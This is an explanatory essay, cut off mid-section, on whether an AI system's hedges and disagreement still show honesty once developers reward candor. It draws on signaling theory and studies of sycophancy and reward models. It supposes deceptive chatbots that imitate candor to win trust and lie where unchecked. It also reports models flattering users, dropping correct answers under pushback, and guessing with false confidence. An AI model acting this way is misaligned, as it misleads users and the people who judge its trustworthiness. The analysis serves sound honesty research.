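# Performative hedging and strategic disagreement once AI candor is rewarded

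## What doubt and disagreement can show about an AI system

An AI system is candid when it says what it believes and how sure it is, even when the listener would prefer a different answer. Most people encounter candor when the system admits doubt or tells them they are wrong, and both look like honesty. People give some trust to a doctor who says "I'm not certain" and to a colleague who says the plan will not work, and they carry this habit over to chatbots.

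Doubt and disagreement are harder to interpret now that developers train for them. In published documents, OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to be open about uncertainty and not to tell users merely what they want to hear. After such training, a system may hedge because it is honest or because hedging was rewarded, and its words can be the same in either case.

### The terms, with one example

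Suppose a museum volunteer writing a plaque asks a chatbot what year the town's railway station opened. The chatbot's best estimate is 1894, and it is about 70 percent sure. The volunteer wants an unqualified answer because the plaque has no room for caveats. A candid reply would still give both the year and the roughly 30 percent chance that it is wrong.

A *hedge* is wording that lowers the stated confidence in a claim, such as "Probably 1894." An *abstention* is a reply that gives no answer, such as "I don't know, but the town archive may have a record." *Disagreement* disputes a claim the user has made. For example, the volunteer writes that the station opened in 1849, and the chatbot replies that this cannot be right because the line reached the town decades later.

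*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or giving in to a user to win approval, rather than because the user is right. For example, a chatbot answers 1894, a user asks "Are you sure?" without giving a reason, and the chatbot apologizes and suggests 1849.

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the volunteer asks for a number and the chatbot answers "70 percent," that one answer cannot show whether the chatbot is well calibrated. Testing this takes a hundred answers given at 70 percent confidence. If the chatbot is well calibrated, about 70 of them should be true.

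It is workable to speak of what a chatbot believes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which a model's internal activations carried information about whether its answer was correct. An *honest system* is one whose statements follow its own best estimate of the truth. A *deceptive system* departs from that estimate when a falsehood serves it. Either can be wrong on a factual question, since an honest system's estimate may be poor, and so may a deceptive system's, even when it has no reason to lie.

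### How reward shapes an answer

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next word well across a huge body of writing. In the second, post-training, the model writes answers to prompts, and the answers are scored by human raters, by another model that imitates human raters, or by a program that compares them with a key. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. In the basic version of this procedure, the score depends on the text of the answer. If raters prefer replies that contain "I may be wrong," the phrase becomes more common, whether or not the model's estimate was uncertain.

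This second stage can also worsen a model's existing calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the model gave to the answer letters matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterward.

### Two inferences from one hedge

A *signal* is observable behavior from which a listener infers something hidden. Suppose a volunteer asks a chatbot for a date to put on a plaque, and it replies, "Probably 1894." The volunteer can infer that the date is uncertain and should be checked in the archive before the foundry casts the plaque. The chatbot also seems honest because it admitted doubt, so the volunteer may trust its other answers too. A mistake about the chatbot's honesty matters more than a mistake about the date's reliability, because it affects how the volunteer judges everything else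 the system says, not just one plaque.

A hedge can be evidence that a claim is uncertain without being evidence that the system is honest. Suppose an operator builds a chatbot to promote a certain brand of insurance, by lying if necessary. The chatbot has no reason to mislead anyone about railway history, and on that subject it hedges exactly where its estimates are weak. A user asking about it is right to take those hedges seriously, but they are not evidence of honesty, because an honest system would have hedged in the same places.

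An honest system might attach "I may be wrong" to about a third of its answers as boilerplate, whether its estimates are good or bad. This is a *reflexive hedge*, one whose presence does not depend on how likely the claim is to be wrong. If the deceptive systems in circulation rarely use such hedges, the hedge is some evidence that the system is honest, but it does not help a reader judge whether a particular estimate is right.

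Disagreement can also be evidence about either the claim or the speaker. When a chatbot says "No, not 1849," that may be evidence that 1849 is wrong, or that the chatbot doesn't flatter users. The two inferences affect each other, since someone who comes to think a speaker is honest will usually believe more of what the speaker says. This has an odd effect with a hedge, which tends to make the user trust the sentence less but its source more.

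### How far one hedge should move a listener

The tool for measuring this is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more often a behavior occurs in one case than in the other. For honesty, it is the share of answers on which honest systems hedge, divided by the share on which deceptive systems hedge. Bayes' rule then says how to update:

odds of honesty after the hedge = odds before × likelihood ratio

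At a ratio of 1 the odds stay where they were, and the hedge has told the listener nothing.

In an invented example, honest systems hedge on 30 percent of answers and deceptive systems on 6 percent before any training for candor. A listener initially thinks a system is equally likely to be honest or deceptive, then sees it hedge once. Out of 100 answers from each kind of system, 36 carry a hedge, and 30 of those come from honest systems, so the probability of honesty rises from 50 to 83 percent. Then developers reward hedging, and the rates become 32 and 29 percent. Now 61 answers carry a hedge, and 32 of those come from honest systems, so a hedge raises the probability of honesty only from 50 to about 52 percent.

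| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest systems hedge on | 30% | 32% |
| Deceptive systems hedge on | 6% | 29% |
| Likelihood ratio of a hedge | 5 | 1.1 |
| Probability of honesty after one hedge | 83% | 52% |
| Probability of honesty after one unhedged answer | 43% | 49% |

In this example, the honest systems' hedging rate moved by only two points, so a developer who examined only those systems would find no fault. Hedging lost most of its value as a signal because the deceptive systems came to hedge almost as often. Waiting for more hedges helps little. Even if each hedge counts as independent evidence, a listener would need 17 of them after training, with no unhedged answers in between, to learn as much as one hedge revealed before training. The result also depends on the listener's initial estimate of the chance that the system is honest. If that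 estimate is only 10 percent, one hedge raises it to 36 percent with the old ratio and to 11 percent with the new one.

A hedge has a separate likelihood ratio as evidence that the claim is wrong, which compares how often the system hedges on wrong answers and on right ones. In an invented example, a system gets one answer in five wrong and hedges on 60 percent of its wrong answers and 20 percent of its right ones. The ratio is 3, and a hedge raises the chance of error from 20 to 43 percent. If honest and deceptive systems both behave this way, a hedge is still decent evidence of error, but its likelihood ratio for honesty is exactly 1.

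The claim's ratio is also much easier to measure, because anyone with an answer key can count hedges on right and wrong answers. Measuring the speaker's ratio requires systems already known to be deceptive.

### How candor came to be rewarded

The push for disagreement started with evidence that chatbots gave way too easily. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews that work. In studies from 2023 and 2024, chat models dropped correct answers in 10 to 80 percent of cases when the user replied with something like "Are you sure?", depending on the model and the wording. In one of the 2023 studies, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues attributed this behavior to training on human approval, which rewards agreement because people like it. Also in 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in large models that had only been pretrained,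 which complicates that explanation.

Yao and colleagues' own experiments partly reconcile the two accounts. They tested 13 saved versions of open models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions, ranging from the raw pretrained model to the released one. Every pretrained model already leaned toward an answer that somebody in the prompt had endorsed, and leaned further for a professor than for a source described as unreliable. But pretrained models largely kept their answer when the user objected without suggesting another, while every post-trained version abandoned it more often. When the objection named an alternative, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones, so a change of answer was a poor guide to whether the model had been unsure. The models were small by current standards, at seven or eight billion parameters, and the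 results may not apply to the largest systems. Still, they support Sharma's explanation for the kind of sycophancy that users notice most.

If reward caused sycophancy, changing the reward might remove it. According to Yao and colleagues, much of the research on remedies does this by subtracting a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. Training then rewards the model for not giving way.

OpenAI had meanwhile begun to write candor into its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The first version, from May 2024, included "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviors, as listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* by the blogger thezvi. By February 2025 the spec also had a rule against sycophancy, as the headings in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* show. The written rule was weak protection, though. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o,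 then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues, three of the four at OpenAI, asked why models so seldom admit ignorance. Part of their answer is that pretraining leaves gaps, because some facts follow no pattern and a model cannot work them out from other facts. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This explains the gaps, but not why models still fill them with confident inventions after a second stage of training meant partly to stop this. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

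Kalai and colleagues argue that tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know." A model with probability *p* of being right therefore expects *p* points from a guess and zero from an abstention, so guessing is favored even when the chance is one in 365, as with an unknown birthday. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never invents anything. Model B is the same except that it always guesses when unsure, and it gets the higher score. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its grading scale may still rank an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

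A comparison reported by IBM Think illustrates the argument. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than a small GPT-5 model because it guessed far more often, but it was wrong 75 percent of the time. The GPT-5 model abstained more and made fewer mistakes.

The diagnosis rests mainly on the assumption that developers tune their models to do well on these scoreboards, since the mathematical step is so short that Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. The assumption is very plausible in a competitive industry, but counting benchmarks does not establish how strongly any particular benchmark shaped any particular model. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, pointed out that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is no use either. Accordingly, Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring to include a stated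 penalty for wrong answers, rather than asking for abstention as such.

Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it to generate training data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter*. As of June 2026, the honesty section asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to disagree with experts where there is good reason, and treats deliberately vague answers given to placate someone as a breach of honesty. The constitution also lists unnecessary caveats among the faults that make Claude annoying and less useful. Anthropic is therefore asking for doubt where it is warranted, which is harder to score than whether an answer expresses doubt at all.

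OpenAI revised its Model Spec twice in the second half of 2026. The August version added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The latest version, of October 29, names honesty and transparency as one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Users may ask for a slanted answer, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they want to hear (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes an example from the new document in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision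 and should get the same balanced account as anyone else.

These documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company is exploring new training methods to get its models to follow the principles reliably.

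## Why rewarding candor may make it uninformative

Developers reward candor so that users can rely on it. One argument holds that the reward makes candor less worth relying on, at least as a sign of honesty. It has four premises:

1. Candor used to be informative because it cost a system approval, and deceptive systems avoided that cost.
2. Listeners trust a candid speaker more, so a deceptive system gains something by imitating one.
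3. A reward for candor removes the cost for honest and deceptive systems alike.
4. A system can learn to display candor without becoming honest.

If all four are true, both kinds of system display candor, and a listener can no longer use it to tell them apart. Economists call this *pooling*. They call it *separating* when the two kinds behave differently and so can be told apart.

Economists have made a similar argument about good deeds. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole model people who vary in altruism and greed and who care about their reputation. Rewarding a good deed creates doubt about why anyone did it. If a town starts paying blood donors, for instance, a neighbor who gives blood may be generous or may need the money. In their model, this doubt can cancel part of the incentive and can even leave people doing less good than before. The drop in good deeds depends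 on people wanting to look generous, to others or to themselves, and there is little reason to expect it of a chatbot in training. But once candor is rewarded, an observer likewise can't tell whether a chatbot's apparent candor is sincere or just a way to earn the reward.

### Spence's condition for a separating signal

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of when a display can separate two kinds of people. An employer can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's example, less productive workers produce 1, more productive workers produce 2, and education doesn't raise either figure. A unit of education costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers ½, counting effort and unpleasantness as well as fees. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

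Suppose the employer requires 1.5 units. A less productive worker who studies that long ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than taking the lower wage of 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better. So only the more productive workers study, and the employer can identify them by their diplomas even though studying taught them nothing. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. Everybody studies if the requirement is below 1, and nobody does if it is above 2.

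The example works because education costs the two groups different amounts. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, gives the general condition:

(f₂ − f₁) / c₁ < e* < (f₂ − f₁) / c₂

Here f₁ and f₂ are what the less and the more productive workers produce, c₁ and c₂ are what a year of education costs each of them, and e* is the number of years the employer requires. The two limits leave room for e* only because c₁ is larger than c₂. If education cost both groups the same, the limits would coincide and no requirement, however high, could separate the groups.

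The same reasoning applies to candor. Suppose a listener's trust is worth 5 to a system. An honest system loses 3 in approval by being candid. A deceptive system loses 7, because it also gives up whatever its falsehoods would have gained. The chatbot that promotes insurance, for example, annoys the customer by admitting the policy's weak points and also loses the sale. On balance, candor leaves the honest system 2 better off and the deceptive one 2 worse off, so only the honest one is candid. Now suppose a developer adds a reward of 6 for candor.

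| Invented example | Honest system | Deceptive system |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the listener's trust | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of candor | 3 | 7 |
| Net gain from candor, no reward | 2 | −2 |
| Net gain from candor, reward of 6 | 8 | 4 |

Both systems are now candid, though any reward above 2 would have been enough to make the deceptive system candid. It still loses 4 more from candor than the honest system does, but that difference no longer matters, because trust and the reward together exceed either system's loss.

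These figures assume that listeners keep fully trusting candid systems. In Spence's model, the employer eventually finds out how productive each worker is and keeps revising wage offers until new evidence no longer contradicts the employer's beliefs. Suppose listeners learn the same way. They give no trust to a system that isn't candid, and the trust they give a candid one is worth 5 times the probability that it is honest.

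If half of all systems are honest and every deceptive system imitates their candor, each deceptive system gains 2.5 in trust and 6 in reward and loses 7. The net gain of 1.5 makes imitation worthwhile, so listeners can't use candor to identify honest systems. If only one system in ten is honest, trust would be worth just 0.5 when every deceptive system imitated candor, and imitation would no longer be worthwhile. Some deceptive systems would then stop, until about 44 percent of them were candid. At that point, seeing candor raises the probability that a system is honest from 10 to 20 percent. A moderate reward can therefore leave candor somewhat informative when listeners are suspicious to begin with. A reward above 7 makes it uninformative even then, because the reward alone exceeds the loss.

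Spence's employer sees a worker's output within months, whereas a chatbot user may sometimes learn that a claim was wrong but rarely learns whether the system was being honest. People could therefore keep trusting candor long after it has stopped distinguishing honest systems from others.

### Mimicry in animals

Imitation of this kind is common in nature. Many hoverflies are harmless but have the black and yellow bands of a wasp, and a bird that has learned to avoid wasps often avoids them too. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, after Henry Walter Bates, who described it in Amazonian butterflies in 1862. The resemblance can evolve without any intent on the fly's part, because birds eat more of the flies that look least like wasps and the others leave more offspring.

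A warning can keep working even when most of the animals displaying it are mimics. Suppose a bird gains 1 unit from eating a hoverfly and loses 9 from being stung by a wasp. The bird does better to avoid banded insects as long as more than one in ten is a wasp, so hoverflies could make up four-fifths of the banded insects in a garden and still be safe.

A cautious bird avoids anything with a wasp's bands, which protects harmless insects that mimic them. Candor is a reason to trust rather than a warning, so a cautious user who cannot tell real candor from imitation will distrust every system that sounds candid, including the honest ones. Honest systems then cannot earn trust by being candid, and users lose advice they could safely have taken.

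### Maynard's honest non-signals

A display can also lose its meaning even if no deceptive system imitates it. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, uses the term *honest non-signals* for real characteristics of a chatbot that don't convey the information they would in a person. Fluency is his clearest example. Someone who talks fluently about tax law has usually studied it, because that is hard to do otherwise. A language model writes fluently about nearly everything, including things it gets wrong, so its fluency is poor evidence of knowledge. Maynard makes the same point about a chatbot's helpfulness and its apparent lack of self-interest.

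He distinguishes these from ordinary cheap signals, such as an advertiser's claim that a product is the best. People discount that claim because they know anybody can make it, and they can see what the advertiser wants. They lack these usual reasons to discount a chatbot's answer, which looks as if it took effort, fits the question closely, and comes with no visible motive.

Hedges do not fit this theory neatly. Maynard lists hedging and hesitation among the cues people use to judge a speaker, and observes that a doctor seems more competent when she says a problem is outside her specialty. Kalai and colleagues noted that before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, so at least some language models contain the information that an informative hedge would need. Maynard thinks models do not naturally signal uncertainty because they do not experience it, which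 is therefore too strong.

Training can still produce hedges that make no use of that information. Maynard gives the example of voice assistants that pause and say "um" because designers wanted them to sound natural, not because the system is unsure. A written "I may be wrong" can have the same origin. This is a problem for one of his suggested remedies, that developers introduce "appropriate uncertainty" and signal the system's limits. Unless the added hedges appear on doubtful claims, they become another honest non-signal, and they are persuasive because people associate hedging with competence.

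*Honest Non-Signals* (Mishra, 2026) extends the idea to apologies. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Mishra altered the picture so that one of the two really was larger, and Claude correctly said so. Mishra then asked whether it was sure, and whether this wasn't the Ebbinghaus illusion. Claude apologized and said the circles were equal. Admitting a mistake is normally a sign of candor, but Claude's first answer had been correct.

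This is a single anecdote. Mishra explains it by how often apologies follow challenges in the training text, but Yao and colleagues' experiments suggest that post-training accounts for much of this kind of retreat. Maynard describes his framework as a source of hypotheses and excludes deliberate manipulation from it. It fits an honest system that hedges by reflex better than a deceptive system posing as an honest one.

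### A trained network did not choose to pay a cost

In the numerical example, each system weighed a drawback against a benefit and chose how to behave. A chatbot does not choose in this way, because training selects its behavior. On this view, the first premise treats selected behavior as if it were a decision.

Signaling theory doesn't require anyone to decide to signal. Spence remarks that a person acquiring an education "need not think of himself as signaling." Rosenstock (2023) describes the evolutionary version in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, which discusses how AI companies show the public that their intentions are good. In the simplest model, each generation copies the previous generation's strategies in proportion to how well they worked. A stable link between messages and meanings can emerge even if no sender or receiver reasons about anything. Rosenstock adds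 that people who equate a signal's meaning with the sender's intention will treat every question about a misleading signal as an accusation. A chatbot's misleading hedges may have no intention behind them.

The objection is stronger against the claim that candor disadvantaged deceptive systems *more*. When the score depends only on the text, a hedge loses the same number of points whichever kind of system wrote it. Training on approval would then make both kinds hedge less, and the figures of 3 and 7 would have to come from something else. The deceptive system's training may also have rewarded what its lies achieved, such as insurance sales, but many training methods don't reward such results.

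Candor might also have gone along with honesty for historical reasons. Perhaps companies that worked on honesty produced chatbots that admitted doubt, while companies that worked on keeping users engaged produced chatbots that flattered them. Listeners could then have learned something from a hedge even though it was never a costly signal. Such a correlation is easier to destroy than one maintained by costly signaling, because nothing maintains it once every company trains its chatbots to admit doubt. The objection therefore weakens the explanation in the first premise but leaves the conclusion about as likely as before.

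It is harder to know how informative candor was before developers rewarded it, because nobody has a collection of systems from that time that are known to be deceptive. The argument that rewarding candor makes it less informative assumes that deceptive systems used to be noticeably less candid than honest ones. This is plausible for systems built to sell or flatter, but much less clear for others.

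### Whether listeners repay candor with trust

The second premise is about people, and Sun and Wang (2026) tested something close to it in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They recruited 250 American adults online and kept the 224 who passed their quality checks. Each participant discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. Sun and Wang picked the subject because opinion on it was evenly divided, with 45 percent of respondents to a preliminary survey positive and 40 percent negative.

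All four chatbots began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Two then adapted to it, stressing only the benefits if the participant was a supporter and only the risks if the participant was a skeptic. The other two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one chatbot was warm and full of praise, and the other was neutral and professional. Participants then rated how artificial, insincere or eager to please the chatbot seemed, and the researchers reversed these ratings to get an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

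| Average authenticity score | Adapted to the participant | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot seemed more authentic when it paid compliments but kept to its balanced position, or when it was neutral but came round to the participant's view. The second combination scored highest. One man who had talked with that version wrote that it seemed to agree with him because he had been making good points, not because of its programming, but it had been instructed to agree with him whatever he said.

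In Sun and Wang's statistical analysis, trust was associated with how authentic a system seemed, so the second premise holds under some conditions and fails under others. A system that flatters its users can gain trust by occasionally keeping to its position, but a sober one may gain more by quietly agreeing, and would then have no need to imitate candor. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that people can often recognize excessive flattery, but that a subtle shift of opinion in a neutral tone is much harder to detect. This is a concern because people can find a system more genuine when it is telling them what they want to hear.

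The experiment also supports the claim that candor lowers approval. The chatbots that kept presenting both sides provoked more irritation and fault-finding than the ones that adapted, averaging 2.75 versus 2.09.

These results have several limitations. The interaction between tone and stance explained only about 2 percent of the variation in authenticity scores. Participants rated the complimentary chatbots barely more complimentary than the neutral ones, at 4.97 against 4.81, and the neutral ones were also more formal, so it is unclear which feature of the tone made the difference. More importantly here, presenting both sides is a mild form of independence. None of the chatbots was meant to tell participants they were wrong about a fact, and the experiment didn't vary hedging.

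### Reward models still mark down doubt

The third premise is that reward has removed the penalty for candor. But much of training still penalizes hedging. Developers often score answers with a *reward model*, the program described earlier that imitates human raters. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models, four of them recent and close to the best, on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the answers and compared the scores.

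A good reward model should score a correct answer above a wrong one even if the correct answer is hedged. When Fein and colleagues hedged the correct answer and left the wrong one plain, the share of comparisons that five reward models got right fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the oldest model to 30.6 for the smallest of the recent ones. On grade-school mathematics, a model that led a standard leaderboard for reward models at the time scored the hedged correct answer higher only 26.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

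Hedging usually did not help wrong answers either. When the same wrong answer was scored with and without a hedge, the leading reward model scored the hedged version higher on only 0.7 percent of the mathematics questions. Most of the other results also favored the unhedged version, though one model favored hedged wrong answers on one set of questions. The penalty for hedging also had little to do with whether the reward model could answer the question correctly. On the mathematics questions that the leading model itself got wrong, it still scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one every time.

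So a chatbot trained mainly against reward models like these would learn to avoid hedging, regardless of its developer's published principles. But Fein and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots with them. The largest companies use private reward models and other sources of reward, which may score hedging differently.

Hedging is still penalized, but that does not make it good evidence of honesty, because the penalty falls equally on honest and deceptive systems. By Spence's condition, an equal penalty cannot separate the two. If the penalty is strong enough, both kinds of system will seldom hedge, which is also pooling. Hedging that persists despite the penalty does need some explanation, which could be an honest disposition instilled elsewhere in training or a separate reward for hedging.

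The penalty is also easy to remove. Fein and colleagues recorded each reward model's internal activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, found the average difference between them, and subtracted activity along that direction. The average drop of 22.6 points almost vanished, and overall accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1 percent. The scores then began to depend on whether doubt was appropriate. On one broad test of knowledge, the leading model preferred the plain version of a correct answer 65 percent of the time on questions it got right and 34 percent of the time on questions it got wrong. Training against such a scorer might produce hedges from which readers could learn something about the claim, but they would still learn nothing about the speaker.

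Reward models may continue to penalize disagreement for longer. On questions they could answer correctly by themselves, a user's wrong suggestion led them to favor the wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. The same sort of subtraction could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or doing some other harm.

Removing a bias can also create the opposite one. Older reward models favored long answers, so developers trained newer ones not to. Fein and colleagues found that several of these newer models penalize length. One picked the correct answer over a wrong one 81 percent of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56 percent of the time when it was padded. A developer who tried to cancel the penalty on hedging could similarly overshoot and reward hedges for their own sake.

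### When honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward

According to the fourth premise, a system can learn to display candor without becoming disposed to be candid. There is a reasonable case that this often won't happen. Suppose a scorer with an answer key gives points only when the system expresses doubt about answers that turn out to be wrong. To earn those points, the system has to estimate how reliable each answer is and word it accordingly. A system that does this is being honest on those questions.

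A deceptive system needs every ability an honest one needs. It also has to recognize when a falsehood would help it, produce one that fits, and avoid doing so where the scorer would notice. If falsehoods never raise the score during training, these extra abilities earn no reward. Simple honesty would get the same score without them, so training might well settle on it. If so, rewarding candor would make more systems honest, and candor would matter less as a test because there would be fewer deceptive systems to detect.

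The strength of this case depends on what the scorer checks. If it only checks for expressions of doubt, the easiest way to score well is to hedge by reflex, which takes no self-knowledge and is simpler than honesty. A reward tied to accuracy prevents this, but a model that always reports its best estimate still earns the same score as one that lies only when lying would benefit it and nobody is checking. The insurance chatbot could get full marks for its doubts about railway dates and still mislead customers about insurance. Experiments are needed to show whether honesty learned on the checked questions spreads to the others.

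The effect of rewarding candor also depends on what the model has already learned. For a model with no settled habit of deceiving, honesty may well be the simplest thing to learn. But a model that already misleads in certain situations might need only a small change to become candid wherever candor is scored, and it could keep misleading elsewhere.

Rosenstock uses *fakeability* to mean how difficult it is to send a signal successfully without doing what the signal is supposed to indicate. A stock caveat is easy to fake as evidence of either self-knowledge or honesty. Doubts that match a system's errors over hundreds of questions are much harder to fake as evidence of self-knowledge, because a system that cannot tell its weak answers from its strong ones will express doubt in the wrong places. They are still easy to fake as evidence of honesty, since a deceptive system can know just as well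 where its answers are weak.

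## Caveats that do not track error

A hedge is *informative* if it appears more often in a model's wrong answers than in its right ones, and *reflexive* if it appears about equally often in both. Most hedges from real models fall somewhere in between.

### Two hedge rates and one summary number

Many researchers combine the two hedge rates into a single figure called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer expresses more doubt than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means every wrong answer expresses more doubt than every right one.

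If a hedge is simply present or absent, the figure depends only on the gap between the two rates:

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (hedge rate on wrong answers − hedge rate on right answers)

This is convenient, but two of the invented systems below have the same AUROC even though they should be treated in opposite ways.

| Invented system | Hedges on wrong answers | Hedges on right answers | AUROC | Likelihood ratio of a hedge |
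|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 60% | 20% | 0.70 | 3 |
| Sparing | 10% | 0% | 0.55 | No upper limit |
| Habitual | 95% | 85% | 0.55 | 1.1 |

The sparing system hedges only when it is wrong, so its hedges always indicate an error, but it does not hedge on nine errors in ten. The habitual system's hedges are almost useless for identifying errors. An AUROC near 0.5 can therefore mean either that hedges are badly placed or that they are rare, and distinguishing the two requires the hedging rates on wrong and correct answers.

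### Five models and 142 questions

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Seventy-eight were general-knowledge questions, mostly from the quiz collection TriviaQA, and the other 64 covered medicine, law and common misconceptions. Each question had a complete version and a version that did not identify the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led replaced his name with "this chief".

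Nobody asked the models to state their confidence, so the hedges were the ones an ordinary user would see. Two raters sorted the wording into three levels: hedged ("I think," "might"), assertive ("definitely"), and a middle level for everything else, including plain statements and, somewhat oddly, "likely."

| | Hedged | Not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 24.7% | 75.3% |
| Share of right answers | 11.1% | 88.9% |
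| Chance that such an answer was wrong | 64.0% | 40.2% |

By the definition above, these hedges were informative. Their likelihood ratio as evidence of error was about 2.2, and hedged answers were still wrong more often after Sadi and colleagues accounted for question difficulty. But the models hedged only about one answer in six. About 44 percent of all attempted answers were wrong, and the error rate was 20 points higher than that for hedged answers but only 4 points lower for unhedged ones. A user who checked only the hedged answers would have caught a quarter of the mistakes. The AUROC, using all three levels of wording, was 0.56.

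The results for incomplete questions were more worrying, because hedging became a weaker sign of error where the models were guessing most. A model that answers an incomplete question has to guess who or what it is about, and the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1 percent on complete questions to 52.0 percent on incomplete ones. Yet the share of wrong answers that were hedged rose only from 22.3 to 27.3 percent, a difference small enough to be chance, while the share of right answers that were hedged doubled from 8.2 to 16.4 percent. A wrong answer was therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be hedged as a right one when the question was complete, but only about 1.7 times as likely when it was incomplete. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned that something was missing or stated what the model had assumed.

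This is good evidence that the models' hedges were weak, but not that reward made them weak. Sadi and colleagues varied the questions, not the training, and they limit their claims to behavior. The models' guessing fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that tests reward guessing, and reward models that penalize hedges would also make hedges scarce. But a model might also hedge badly because it has little information about its own reliability, or because people hedge badly in the text it learned from. Separating these explanations would require comparing versions of the same model trained with and without the reward.

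The setup may also have made the hedges look worse than they usually are. The instructions asked for concise answers, and the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The raters agreed only moderately about the wording at first, but agreed fully after rereading the definitions and scoring it again.

### Larger models and private vocabularies

Sadi and colleagues tested no proprietary models, but Radau (2026) tested three in *MRI-Eval*. He put 1,365 questions about magnetic resonance imaging to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Llama 3.3 70B, and searched their 5,460 free-text answers for words like "maybe" and "possibly." He found no reliable relationship between these words and wrong answers.

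The hedges could have tracked a large difference in accuracy between topics. The three proprietary models were right 92 to 96 percent of the time on questions about how tissue properties affect image contrast, but only 26 to 30 percent of the time on questions about operating one manufacturer's scanners. A model could have made its hedges informative by hedging on every question about the scanner's controls. Radau did this analysis after the fact, in one specialist field, with another AI model grading the answers a little too strictly. Still, it suggests that better models do not automatically hedge better.

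The models may have information about their reliability that they don't normally express. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues compared models' answers to plain questions with their answers when told to hedge if unsure. To score the wording, they paid people to rate the confidence of thousands of hedged sentences from 0 to 100, then trained a small model to reproduce the ratings. On SimpleQA, the instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82, but GPT-5's only from 0.50 to 0.53. A refusal to answer was scored as zero confidence, so some of Claude's improvement may have come from declining questions rather than hedging better.

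Scores like these assume that a model uses "perhaps" as people do. But a model could consistently use "perhaps" when its confidence is high and "I believe" when it is low. Its hedges would then be informative to anyone who had learned the pattern. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such patterns in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question repeatedly and counting how many new answers contradicted the sentence. Then they averaged these estimates for each hedging phrase the model used.

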